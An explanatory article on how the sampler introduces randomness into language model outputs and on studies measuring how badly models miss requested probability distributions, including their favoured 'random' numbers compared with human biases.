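# Whether language models know that their outputs are random, and whether they can randomize on purpose

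## How does randomness enter a language model's output?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next, and a separate program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is why asking ChatGPT or Claude the same question twice can produce two different answers.

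Some tasks depend on that variation, though for many purposes it hardly matters. A social scientist who uses a model to simulate a thousand survey respondents needs its answers to match the distribution of opinions among the public. A program that plays rock-paper-scissors must use a mixed strategy, picking each move with a set probability, or its opponent will learn to predict it. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which a model receives the same prompt for a fair coin flip 100 times. No single reply is right or wrong, so the model can be judged only by the share of heads across all 100 replies. The frequencies requested in a prompt are called its target distribution.

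Language models often miss such targets by a wide margin. They may not know that chance selects their words, but the misses don't prove it, because of how the draw works.

### One step of generation

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A model also generates text in this order, one token at a time. Suppose the text so far asks for a coin flip. The network, a long fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, takes in that text and outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more likely token.

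Logits can be negative and need not add up to 1, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. If "Heads" has a logit of 2.0, "Tails" has 1.15 and every other token has a far lower logit, the results for "Heads" and "Tails" are about 7.4 and 3.2, which gives them probabilities of about 70% and 30%. The full list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution.

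The sampler, a program, then draws one token. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes it as a function with two inputs, the next-token distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 from an outside generator. If "Heads" has a probability of 70%, it takes up the first 70% of a line from 0 to 1, and "Tails" takes up the rest. A random number of 0.64 falls in the "Heads" section, and 0.81 falls in the "Tails" section. The sampler adds the chosen token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

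In principle, the same text always gives the same logits, and the randomness comes entirely from the random number used to draw a token. Once that number is given, the draw is deterministic too. (In practice, the network's results can differ slightly between runs even without a deliberate draw, as a later section discusses.) LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a sampler that takes its noise from a seed, a starting value from which a fixed procedure computes a random-looking result. With that sampler, the same input and seed always give the same token.

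Gu, De and colleagues (2026) therefore call the sampling step "external to the model" in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. The number 0.64 never enters the network. At the next step, the network receives the word "Heads" as part of the text, with no record of how close the draw came to going the other way.

### What the sampler's settings can change

The sampler can reshape the distribution before it draws a token. The best-known setting for this is temperature, T, which Holtzman and colleagues define as a number that divides every logit before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1. For the 70/30 coin at T = 0.5, the power is 2. Squaring gives 0.49 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum of 0.58 gives about 84% and 16%. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and temperatures above 1 flatten it.

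| Network's probabilities | At T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 70 / 30 | 84 / 16 | 70 / 30 | 60 / 40 |
| 95 / 5 | 99.7 / 0.3 | 95 / 5 | 81 / 19 |

Two equally likely tokens stay equally likely at every temperature above 0, because equal numbers raised to the same power remain equal. At T = 0, by convention, the sampler stops drawing at random and always takes the most likely token, so even a very small difference in probability determines the output. In Simmons's example, a network that gives "Heads" 51% and "Tails" 49% answers "Heads" every time at T = 0.

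Holtzman and colleagues introduced a second setting, top-p truncation, because samplers drew from the thousands of very unlikely tokens in a vocabulary often enough to make long texts incoherent. With top-p, the sampler keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p at 0.9, it keeps both sides of a 70/30 coin, because 70% is less than 90%. With a 95/5 coin, "Heads" reaches the threshold alone, so the sampler never outputs "Tails", which should appear about once in twenty calls.

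Temperature and truncation compound each other's effects. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes a procedure that applies temperature first and truncation second. Gu and colleagues ran Qwen3, a family of models with downloadable weights, at its recommended settings of T = 0.6 and p = 0.95. Applied in that order, those settings remove the rarer option from any one-token, two-way choice more lopsided than about 85/15. If a network were asked to say "Tails" one time in ten and gave it a probability of exactly 10%, it would still never produce "Tails" under these settings.

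So the sampler can spoil a good distribution, but it is much less able to repair a bad one. Changing the temperature never changes which option is most likely, and it can't turn a 50/50 split into 70/30. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the gap between the two highest logits when they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to follow a stated distribution. On some targets the gap exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. A 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. Reducing the gap that far would take a temperature near 17, but the API, which other programs use to call the model, allowed at most 2. A temperature that high would also make many irrelevant tokens more likely.

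Whoever calls the model can choose these settings only if the provider allows it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities from calls to GPT-6 Astra. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets temperature or top-p to a non-default value. An outside experimenter studying GPT-6 Astra therefore can't adjust the sampling or see the probabilities, and has to estimate them by counting how often each answer appears.

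### Why a fair coin needs no view of the draw

A person making up coin flips has to supply the unpredictability, and people are known to be poor at this. For a language model, the sampler supplies it. If the network gives "Heads" and "Tails" 50% each, the sampler picks one at random, and over many calls the answers come out like the flips of a fair coin. The network only has to produce two equal logits, which can be the same on every call. It doesn't need access to the random number, a record of its earlier answers, or any representation of the fact that a sampler exists.

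The same reasoning helps locate the error when a model flips a coin with the wrong odds. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) asked a small Qwen model to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. The network gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8%, so a sampler that draws correctly from that distribution will return heads about two times in three. The network could have avoided this by giving "Heads" a probability of 0.5%, without any knowledge of the draw.

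With an uneven target, the probability the network should assign depends on the temperature. To produce 70% heads at T = 1, it should give heads a probability of 70%. At T = 0.5, the sampler would turn that into 84%, so the network would have to aim for about 60% instead. To hit an uneven target exactly, a model must therefore either know the temperature or have learned to compensate for it in training. A one-token fair coin is the special case where the model doesn't need to do either, because temperature leaves a 50/50 split unchanged. This makes it the cleanest test of whether a model can assign the right probabilities to its answers.

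### Answers of more than one token

The sampler draws individual tokens, but the answer a user cares about can span several. Gu and colleagues point out that the actions "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the choice between them depends entirely on the second draw.

That case is easy to handle. If we add a third action, "fire", and want all three equally often, "move" needs a probability of two thirds at the first step and "fire" one third, with an even split between "left" and "right" afterwards. A network that divides the first step evenly between the two tokens will fire half the time and move in each direction a quarter of the time. The network therefore has to account for how many answers begin with each token when it chooses the first one. Numbers make this harder. If a model writes digit by digit, a uniform pick from 1 to 100 requires a probability of 12% for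 an opening "1" (which begins 1, 10 through 19, and 100) and 11% for every other opening digit. After the "1", a "0" needs twice the probability of any other digit, because both 10 and 100 begin with "10".

Temperature can distort even correct branch probabilities because it acts on each token separately. Suppose the network gives the three actions exactly equal probability, with a first step that splits two thirds to one third and a second that divides the larger branch evenly. At T = 0.5 the first step sharpens to 80/20, and the actions come out at 40%, 40% and 20%. Temperature is therefore guaranteed to preserve an even split only when the options are single tokens, not longer phrases.

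A model can state the same outcome in different ways, such as "Heads", "H" and "The coin landed on heads", so Arabi and colleagues define the probability of an outcome as the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that state it. This definition matters most for models that produce written reasoning, text that the model writes before its answer and can use to compute it. If 60% of a model's reasoning passages argued for heads and 40% for tails, and the final word always followed the argument, the last token would be nearly certain in every call. The model would still answer heads only 60% of the time, because the randomness entered during the reasoning. For this reason, Gu and colleagues turned the reasoning off when they wanted to read a model's probabilities directly.

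### Measuring the miss

Researchers need a single number for how far a model lands from its target, and the usual choice is the total variation distance, or TV. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

If a prompt asks for a fair coin flip and the model outputs heads 70% of the time, the probabilities of heads and tails each differ from the target by 0.2. TV is half the sum of these differences, which is also 0.2. To match a fair coin, 20 of every 100 answers would have to change from heads to tails. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcome. The network with the 51/49 coin scores 0.01 when the sampler draws at random and 0.5 when the sampler always takes the likelier side. The highest possible score for a two-sided coin against a fair target is 0.5.

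Any finite experiment will show some TV, even if the sampler is perfect. A fair coin flipped 100 times will show a TV of about 0.04 on average, because it rarely lands on exactly 50 heads. This expected TV rises with the number of options. A perfect sampler that picks from 1 to 100 would show about 0.27 after 200 picks, since many numbers would not yet have come up. Arabi and colleagues subtract the expected TV and report the remainder as "excess TV". Many other results in the field are raw values, so interpreting them requires knowing the number of calls and options.

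How the answers were collected also matters. Independent calls are separate requests with the same prompt, and none contains the answers to the others. In batch generation, the experimenter asks for many random values in one response, so later values can depend on earlier ones. A batch can therefore score well on TV without being random. For example, a model that always alternates heads and tails has a TV of 0.

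In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to make two decisions in one response. When each decision was supposed to be "1" 49% of the time, the first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". The average was close to the requested rate, but anyone who knew the pattern could have predicted both answers. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) criticizes an earlier study for drawing all its samples from one response, which meant it could not show whether a model can sample independently. Independent calls are better evidence of what a model does with the sampler's randomness, because the model has no earlier answers to balance against.

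### Awareness and ability

Whether a model knows that its answers can vary between calls is a separate question from whether it can make them vary at a chosen rate, though the two are easy to confuse.

A language model can randomize without knowing that its outputs are random. A base model, for example, has learned only to predict text. If its training text contains coin flips that land heads and tails about equally often, learning to predict that text pushes the model towards giving each outcome equal probability. It will then simulate a coin flip passably well, with no notion of the sampler that picks its output from those probabilities.

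Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three successive stages for the open model OLMo 2 7B: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Arabi and colleagues observe that standard post-training rewards score each response by itself, whereas a frequency is a property of many responses. If a model is asked to flip a coin, the answer "Heads" therefore earns the same score whether the model says it half the time or every time.

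Knowing the right odds doesn't guarantee that a model can follow them. Yang and Zhang gave five models a task from genetics, in which a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well and the best policy was to assign it to gene A 40% of the time. All five models worked out the 40% in their written reasoning, but over repeated independent calls they almost never chose gene A. Knowing the right odds is also different from knowing that one's own outputs are random, because a model can work out that 40/60 is a good policy without representing anything about its own next call.

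Awareness could still help in practice, because a model that knew its one-token choices were lopsided might instead compute its choice from text that it writes first. But how well a model simulates a coin flip doesn't prove whether it knows that its outputs are random. A model can be trained on a hundred accurate explanations of sampling and still put nearly all its probability on "Heads". Counting answers over independent calls can show how well a model randomizes. Testing whether it expects its answers to vary requires asking it to predict what further calls would return, then making those calls.

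## How closely do models match a requested frequency?

Language models have missed requested frequencies since researchers began measuring them. According to *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Hopkins, Renda and Carbin reported in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (2023) that models kept returning the same few integers. Later studies tested newer models on many more targets, with hundreds or thousands of calls for each. The misses are still large, but their size depends considerably on how the experimenter asks.

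### A step instead of a slope

In November 2025, Yang and Zhang told a model to answer "1" with probability p and "0" the rest of the time, sent the same prompt in 100 independent calls, and counted the ones. They repeated this with other values of p. If a model followed the instruction, a request for 30% would produce about 30 ones, and a graph of the number of ones against p would rise in a straight line.

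When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is asked to answer "1" with a given probability, its share of ones stays near zero for requested probabilities below 50%, then jumps to nearly 100% above that. At a requested 45%, it answered "1" in 2 calls out of 100. Yang and Zhang found the same jump in all eight models they tested, and setting Gemini's temperature to its maximum of 2 barely changed the results.

A one-point change in the requested share was enough to reverse a strong preference. When the prompt asked for "sun" and "moon" equally often, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" 98% of the time. When the prompt asked for "sun" 49% of the time and still listed it first, the model never chose it.

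Always picking the more likely option is the best way to predict a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, betting on heads every time wins 60% of the bets, while betting on heads only 60% of the time wins 52%. The models answer as if the prompt had asked them to predict the coin's flips rather than simulate them.

With three options, some models no longer reliably pick even the likeliest one. Yang and Zhang fixed the requested share of "1" at 40%, varied the share of "2", and left the rest to "0". Whenever "1" was the likeliest answer, all five models in this test gave it nearly every time. But when the targets were 50% for "0", 40% for "1" and 10% for "2", the share of "0" ranged from none of the answers to all of them, depending on the model.

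A year later, Foster (2026) still found the two-option step. *Do Language Models Mix?*, dated 3 November 2026, tested three commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each prompt offered two letters and gave the probability with which the model should choose one of them, the "named" letter. Foster used nine probabilities and collected 120 answers for each, all from separate conversations, and the models reasoned before answering. The prompts rotated through three pairs of letters and both listing orders so that a bias toward one letter or position would not distort the totals. Foster also tested Qwen3.8 27B, a model with downloadable weights, with reasoning on and off, collecting 480 answers per probability in each mode.

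The table gives the percentage of answers that chose the named letter.

| Requested | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8, reasoning on | Qwen3.8, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 25% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 33% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| 50% | 63 | 84 | 51 | 77 | 66 |
| 67% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| 75% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
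| 90% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

Over the eight uneven targets, an accurate sampler would pick the less likely letter about 166 times in 960 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never picked it, and GPT-6 Luna picked it six times.

Foster also averages each model's error over the nine targets, in percentage points. With two options, this error equals TV. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed by 15.5 points on average, Claude Haiku 5.5 by 16.8 and GPT-6 Luna by 18.7. With this many answers, chance alone would give a perfect sampler an error of about 2.5 points. A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split the 50% case evenly, would miss by 15.4. Always choosing the likelier letter therefore accounts for nearly all of the error, and an uneven split in the 50% case accounts for the rest.

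Gemini's 51% at the 50% target is the average of two misses. The model chose the named letter 35% of the time when the prompt listed that letter first and 67% of the time when it came second. Testing only one order would have shown a clear bias toward or away from the named letter.

None of these three was its maker's most capable model at the time, so the results leave open whether a stronger one does better.

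### Digits, decimals and bell curves

Most studies give models more than two options. In April 2026, Gu and colleagues reported testing two Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro on three targets: a digit from 0 to 9 with equal chances, a decimal between 0 and 1 with equal chances, and a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). They made 1,024 independent calls per target, requesting one value in each.

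The p-value here is the probability that a perfect sampler would, by luck, land at least as far from the target as the model did. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 5% as evidence of a real difference. Across the four models and three targets, the largest p-value was about 10⁻⁴², which effectively rules out luck.

A tiny p-value doesn't measure how big the miss is, because even a slightly uneven die will produce one if rolled often enough. Gu and colleagues give a better idea of the size with a task in which the model guards four servers, A to D, and picks one to inspect on each call. Under the prompt's instructions, every server should have an equal chance of selection, so that an attacker can't exploit a pattern. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C about 70% of the time, B about 30%, and A and D almost never. An attacker who had watched Gemini 3.1 Pro and hit the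 least-inspected server would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against an even split.

These results come from a handful of models with many calls each. In *One Token Is Enough* (July 2026), Bruckner instead tested 165 models with at most 30 calls per prompt at temperature 1. Bruckner wanted to recognize a model by its answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", and wrote ten such requests in four languages and switched reasoning off. In the median case, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time.

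The median entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are, was 1 bit, the same as a single fair coin flip. An even pick from 1 to 100 has 6.6 bits. Thirty calls can show at most 4.9 bits, which explains part of the gap, but a good sampler would still have scored far above 1 on the number task. The medians also include coin flips, where 1 bit is ideal, and two requests for a favourite number or colour, where repeating an answer is not a mistake. Bruckner had to leave out models whose reasoning can't be turned off. The census shows how widespread narrow answers are when models respond immediately, but it measures less precisely how far each model misses a stated target.

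*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, is the main source for a wider range of targets. The researchers asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for values from 15 distributions, ranging from a biased coin to distributions that engineers use to model equipment failure. They collected 1,000 values from independent calls at temperature 1 without truncation, and counted a target as passed when the p-value was above 1%. A perfect sampler would pass 99% of the time. Ten models failed every target, and the other passed only one, a coin that should come up "1" in 70% of calls.

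With 1,000 calls, a coin that came up "1" 74% of the time instead of 70% would fail, so the pass rates don't distinguish small misses from large ones. The paper also gives distances, which show that most of the misses were much larger. For the coin, the distance is the gap between the observed and reference frequencies. Seven of the 11 models scored between 0.29 and 0.32, about what a model would score by answering "1" every time. That fits the step in Yang and Zhang's results.

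For continuous targets, the paper uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the model's values would have to move to match the target. When the target was an even spread between 0 and 1, independent calls typically scored about 0.15. A model that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so most of these models did only moderately better than a constant answer.

The same errors appear in more ordinary work. *Bad Dice Players* asked six of the models to write 1,000 medical exam questions, one per call, with the correct answer spread evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of questions and at A in 4.5%. In another task, the models wrote descriptions of people for an image generator, following US census proportions. The prompt asked for 20% Hispanic and 6.5% Asian people, but GPT-4o described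 no Hispanic people and made 33.5% of the people Asian. Someone who read only a few of these descriptions would probably not notice anything wrong.

### How KS@100 scores a model

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem. It has 448 tasks and a score that counts how many distributions a model can reproduce. Some tasks name a distribution. Others describe a situation, show a short program that uses random numbers, or ask for a list in random order.

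In one task, the model must draw a value from a Poisson distribution with a rate of 18, which describes how many events happen in an interval when the average is 18. To score the model, the researchers collect 100 numbers from it, one per call, and draw 10,000 reference numbers from the true distribution. For every possible value, they compare the share of the model's numbers at or below it with the share of the reference numbers at or below it. The largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the "KS" in the score's name.

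Suppose a model answers 18 every time. None of its answers are 17 or lower, but about 47% of the true distribution is, so the largest difference is about 0.47. The test converts this difference into a p-value, and the model passes the task if the p-value is at least 0.0001. With 100 answers, that allows a difference of up to roughly 0.22, so the model that always answers 18 fails. KS@100 is the percentage of tasks that a model passes.

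This is a lenient test. A coin that should land heads half the time would pass with 70 heads in 100, because its frequency is off by only 0.20. A real random number generator scores 100%. The best model in the June 2026 results, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed 32.6% of tasks. GPT-4o passed 23.9%, GPT-5.4 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.7%. Qwen3.5-2B passed 17.7%, more than GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, though it is far smaller than either, so general ability is a poor guide to this skill.

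The scores depend heavily on how many answers the test looks at. Abaskohi and colleagues computed the same pass rate for smaller samples:

| Answers per task | Nemotron-3 Super 120B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 88.6% | 88.1% | 76.7% |
| 20 | 77.2% | 63.0% | 33.8% |
| 50 | 51.9% | 30.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 32.6% | 15.2% | 4.7% |

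With one answer, every model scores 100%, because a single number is almost never enough evidence to reject a distribution. For example, 18 is a plausible answer to the Poisson task, but someone who saw only that answer couldn't tell whether the model would say 14 or 23 on another call. Ten answers of 18 would still pass the test, but fifty would fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 loses most of its passes between 10 and 50 answers, roughly the range where a model that gives nearly the same plausible answer every time would lose them.

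A model's overall score can also differ widely from its score on one kind of task. Nemotron-3 Super passed only 3.3% of the 30 tasks that describe real systems, such as competing processes on a computer. Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model that scored 8.1% overall, passed 59.1% of them. On the shuffling tasks, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none, while Llama-3.2-1B and several others passed about 37%. There are only about 20 shuffling tasks, so a difference of one or two tasks means little, but these gaps are larger.

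### Reasoning before the answer

Abaskohi and colleagues switched reasoning off for all of those scores. Many people use these models with reasoning on, so it matters whether the low scores come only from forcing an immediate answer.

In a separate test on the text and code tasks, the team gave four models up to 4,096 tokens to reason and answer. KS@100 rose by 1.0 percentage point to 36.4% for Nemotron-3 Super. It rose by 3.5 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2.3 for Qwen3-32B, and didn't change for Qwen3.5-35B. The team didn't run this test on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so their low scores are for immediate answers only.

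Qwen3.5-35B tended to settle on the same final number across calls, even though its reasoning mentioned a much wider range of candidates. With 20 answers, scoring numbers from the reasoning instead of the final answers raised the pass rate from 17.1% to 47.5%. But for Nemotron-3 Super and DeepSeek V3.2, numbers taken from the reasoning scored much worse than the final answers, so this isn't a general way to get a better sample.

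Reasoning can also make models less accurate. In Foster's two-letter task, Qwen3.8's average error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. The last two columns of the earlier table show why. Without reasoning, the model chose the named letter 21% of the time when the target was 25%, and 31% when the target was 33%. It did badly at other targets, but its answers still varied with the requested percentage. With reasoning, it always chose the more likely letter. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning changed in a similar way. Over the uneven targets, it chose the less likely letter 1,450 times in 3,840 immediate answers, but only 46 times with reasoning. An accurate sampler would have chosen it about 666 times, so the model went from choosing it too often to choosing it too rarely.

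The models' written reasoning offers a partial explanation. Foster searched the reasoning of Google's Gemma 4 31B for phrases that report the result of an imagined draw, such as a number "rolled", and found them in 64.5% of its replies. Yet the model chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies with an uneven target. An imagined draw is only as random as the words that describe it, and that randomness apparently didn't affect Gemma's final choice.

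Results on wider ranges suggest the opposite. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3 for a uniformly random number from 1 to 100 with reasoning off, it returned 42 every time, and its bias was milder with reasoning on. Reasoning may add some variety when there are many candidates and remove it when the prompt already identifies one option as likelier, but the two studies used different models and prompts, so they don't establish this. The models did not sample accurately in any of these experiments, with or without reasoning.

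### Why batches look better

Models do better when they produce many values in one response. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, the same 11 models also wrote 1,000 values in a single batch for each of the 15 distributions. The best model passed 40% of them and the median model passed 7%, compared with a median of zero for independent calls. For the even spread between 0 and 1, the typical distance fell from about 0.15 to as little as 0.01.

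Generating values in a batch helps because the model can balance new values against earlier ones. If the list contains many 7s and no 3s, the model can raise the probability of a 3, but the values are then no longer independent.

Gu and colleagues separated these effects by having Gemini 2.5 Pro generate digits from 0 to 9 in four ways: independent calls, sequential calls with all earlier answers in the prompt, sequential calls with only the latest answer, and batches of 1,024. When the prompt included all earlier answers, the totals were roughly even, but the model tended to jump away from digits it had just used. When the prompt included only the latest answer, which is too little to balance against, the model kept moving between low digits and 7, so the totals were badly uneven. Batches sometimes matched the even target fairly well, but one repeated its values every 10 places, which made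 the order predictable.

KS@100, like TV, can't detect such a pattern. When Abaskohi and colleagues asked Nemotron-3 Super for 10 values per call instead of one, its KS@100 on the text and code tasks rose by 17 points to 52%. That is a real improvement in the overall mix, but it doesn't show that the values were independent.

Counting how many responses contain no "1", exactly one, or more gives a better check. In November 2025, Yang and Zhang asked for ten decisions in one response, each with a 15% chance of "1", and repeated the request 1,000 times. If the decisions were independent, about 35% of the responses would contain exactly one "1" and about 20% would contain none. Most of the five models gave exactly one "1" far too often. The model the study calls Qwen 3 gave no "1" in 98.8% of responses.

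Foster found the same excessive regularity in November 2026, using separate calls that showed each model its earlier choices. With an even target, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. Independent fair coin flips would produce that split in about 12 of 48 sequences. Seeing their earlier choices barely helped the three commercial models at uneven targets, and they still chose the more likely letter almost every time.

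*FLIPS* (2026) had models write random sequences using two tokens and recorded the probabilities at each position. Generally, the two tokens were close to equally likely at fewer than a quarter of the positions, though the pair 0 and 1 was an exception. At most of the other positions, the network had largely settled the choice before the sampler drew. Most of the variety in a varied-looking sequence can therefore come from the pattern the network is following rather than from the sampler.

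A program that requests a batch and keeps only one value still gets a biased answer, and its user also pays for the discarded values. Gu and colleagues ran their batches several times and compared the opening values across runs. The first and second values didn't follow the target, and with Gaussian targets every batch opened with a number from the same very narrow range. Later values can be biased too. Yang and Zhang found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over ten decisions came fairly close to the requested frequency, but its ninth and tenth decisions, taken separately, were still far from it.

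## Which answers do models favour when asked to be random?

Many of the patterns in models' repeated answers resemble human ones. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for random picks in several formats, 200 times each. It chose 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, 42 in 78% of calls for a number from 1 to 100, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model chose 37 in 52% of calls.

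People favour 7 too, though less strongly than models do. When the polling company YouGov asked Britons for a number between one and ten, 33% picked 7, and respondents tended to avoid 1, 2, 9 and 10.

### Why people pick 7

In 1976, the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka published the best-known explanation for why people favour 7. They asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across their study and three earlier ones, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7, almost three times the 10% expected if every digit were equally likely (summarized in Ansari 2026, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*).

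People may favour 7 because it is culturally special, as in the seven days of the week, but its popularity depends on the question. In two of Kubovy and Psotka's follow-up experiments, described by the writer Ian Leslie, only about 17% of people chose 7 when asked for a number from 6 to 15. About the same share chose it when asked for a number from 0 to 9 with "like 7" casually added.

Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous. They conjectured that people rule out 0 and 1 as endpoints, 5 as a midpoint, the even digits, and the multiples of 3, which leaves only 7.

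*A short note on number preference* (Gauvrit and Delahaye, 2011) describes Griffiths and Tenenbaum's mathematical version of this idea. A random choice makes every digit equally probable, but people may instead be judging how probable it is that the choice was random, given the digit. A 0 or a 2 could have come from a simple rule, such as taking the first number or the first even one. A 7 fits no obvious rule, so it looks like better evidence of a random choice.

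### Computing a model's favourites exactly

Most studies find a model's favourites by counting its answers. Ansari instead computed the probability of every possible answer from the model's next-token distributions, which removes sampling error. The study covers 18 lines of fairly small models with downloadable weights. Ansari prompted them for a random integer from 1 to N, with N set to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100.

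To find the probability of the answer 17, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of the tokens that spell it, then multiplied the result by the probability that the model stops there, either by ending the response or by starting a new line. Most models have different tokens for "17" with and without a space in front, so Ansari did the calculation for both and added the results.

The stopping probability matters because "1" is also the beginning of "17". Suppose a model that writes digit by digit opens with "1" 80% of the time, then stops in only 1% of those cases and continues with "7" in the rest. The probability of the answer 1 is then 0.8%, but a calculation that left out the stopping step would put it at 80%.

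Ansari then divided each number's probability by the total for all valid numbers, because some models often start with something else. Qwen3-0.6B gave a bare number only about 21% of the time at N=30, and its most likely first word was "Sure". Ansari checked the computed probabilities for this model only, by drawing 5,000 responses at temperature 0.7. The most probable number, 15, had a computed probability of 57.9% and made up 58.7% of the valid sampled answers.

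The study compares base models with "tuned" models, which have been through post-training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Ansari showed them two example questions with answers and let them continue the pattern. Some of the gap between base and tuned models could come from this difference in prompts.

### Endpoints, round numbers and odd numbers

The table gives the median results at N=100, where 1.00 means no preference. The first two rows compare the probability of an endpoint with the average probability of the numbers between the endpoints. The next two compare a group's total probability with what it would be if every number were equally likely, and the last compares odd numbers with even ones.

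| Numbers from 1 to 100 | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 | 0.36 | below 0.0001 |
| The number 100 | 0.41 | below 0.0001 |
| Multiples of 10, without 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Odd relative to even | 1.16 | 2.09 |

Base models return the endpoints of the range less often than other numbers, and tuned models almost never return them. The contrast is sharper for round numbers: base models pick multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict, while tuned models almost never do.

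The preference for odd numbers is weaker and less consistent. A model that avoids 10, 20 and 30 will lean towards odd numbers anyway, so Ansari removed the multiples of 5, the endpoints and the model's favourite before comparing odd and even numbers. Ansari tested most tuned models both with and without "Answer:" already written for them, giving 33 cases. Of these, 27 leaned towards odd numbers at N=100, but only 21 did at N=20 or N=30. When Ansari removed each model's three most likely numbers instead of one, the odd-to-even ratio at N=100 fell from 2.09 to 1.20, so much of the preference comes from a few popular odd numbers.

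Models' tendencies to avoid endpoints and favour odd numbers fit Kubovy and Psotka's explanation, but their tendency to choose the midpoint of a short range does not. When the range is 1 to 5, the favourite in 30 of the 33 tuned cases is 3.

Their explanation doesn't mention round numbers, but other data show that people avoid them too. Wang, Potter van Loon and colleagues (2016), in *Number preferences in lotteries*, analysed over 500,000 entries in a Dutch casino game in which people picked numbers from 0 to 36. Players chose multiples of ten about 7% less often than other even numbers, and slightly preferred odd numbers to even ones. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, cites an informal survey of 200,000 people by the YouTube channel Veritasium, in which multiples of ten were the least popular choices from 1 to 100. The lottery effect is tiny compared with the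 one in tuned models, but lottery players often use birthdays and may not be trying to look random.

### Models don't share one favourite number

Tuned models mostly agree on a favourite when the range is small. They agree much less above 10, as Ansari's counts show.

| Range | Most common favourite, tuned | Cases out of 33 | Most common favourite, base | Models out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 13 |
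| 1–10 | 7 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| 1–30 | 17 | 14 | 17 | 6 |
| 1–100 | 42 | 13 | 50 | 4 |

Post-training doesn't consistently make models more likely to pick 17, which has a reputation as the typical "random" number. At N=30, the tuned model gave 17 a higher probability than the base model did in ten of the 15 pairs that Ansari could compare, and a lower probability in the other five. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the probability rose from 3% to nearly 100%. In Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 18% to 0.04% because the tuned model almost always picked 15.

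Jang and colleagues found similar variety when they asked five other model families for a number from 1 to 100. The families' favourites were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. The choice of 1 is an exception to the strongest pattern in Ansari's data, which is that models avoid the endpoints of the range.

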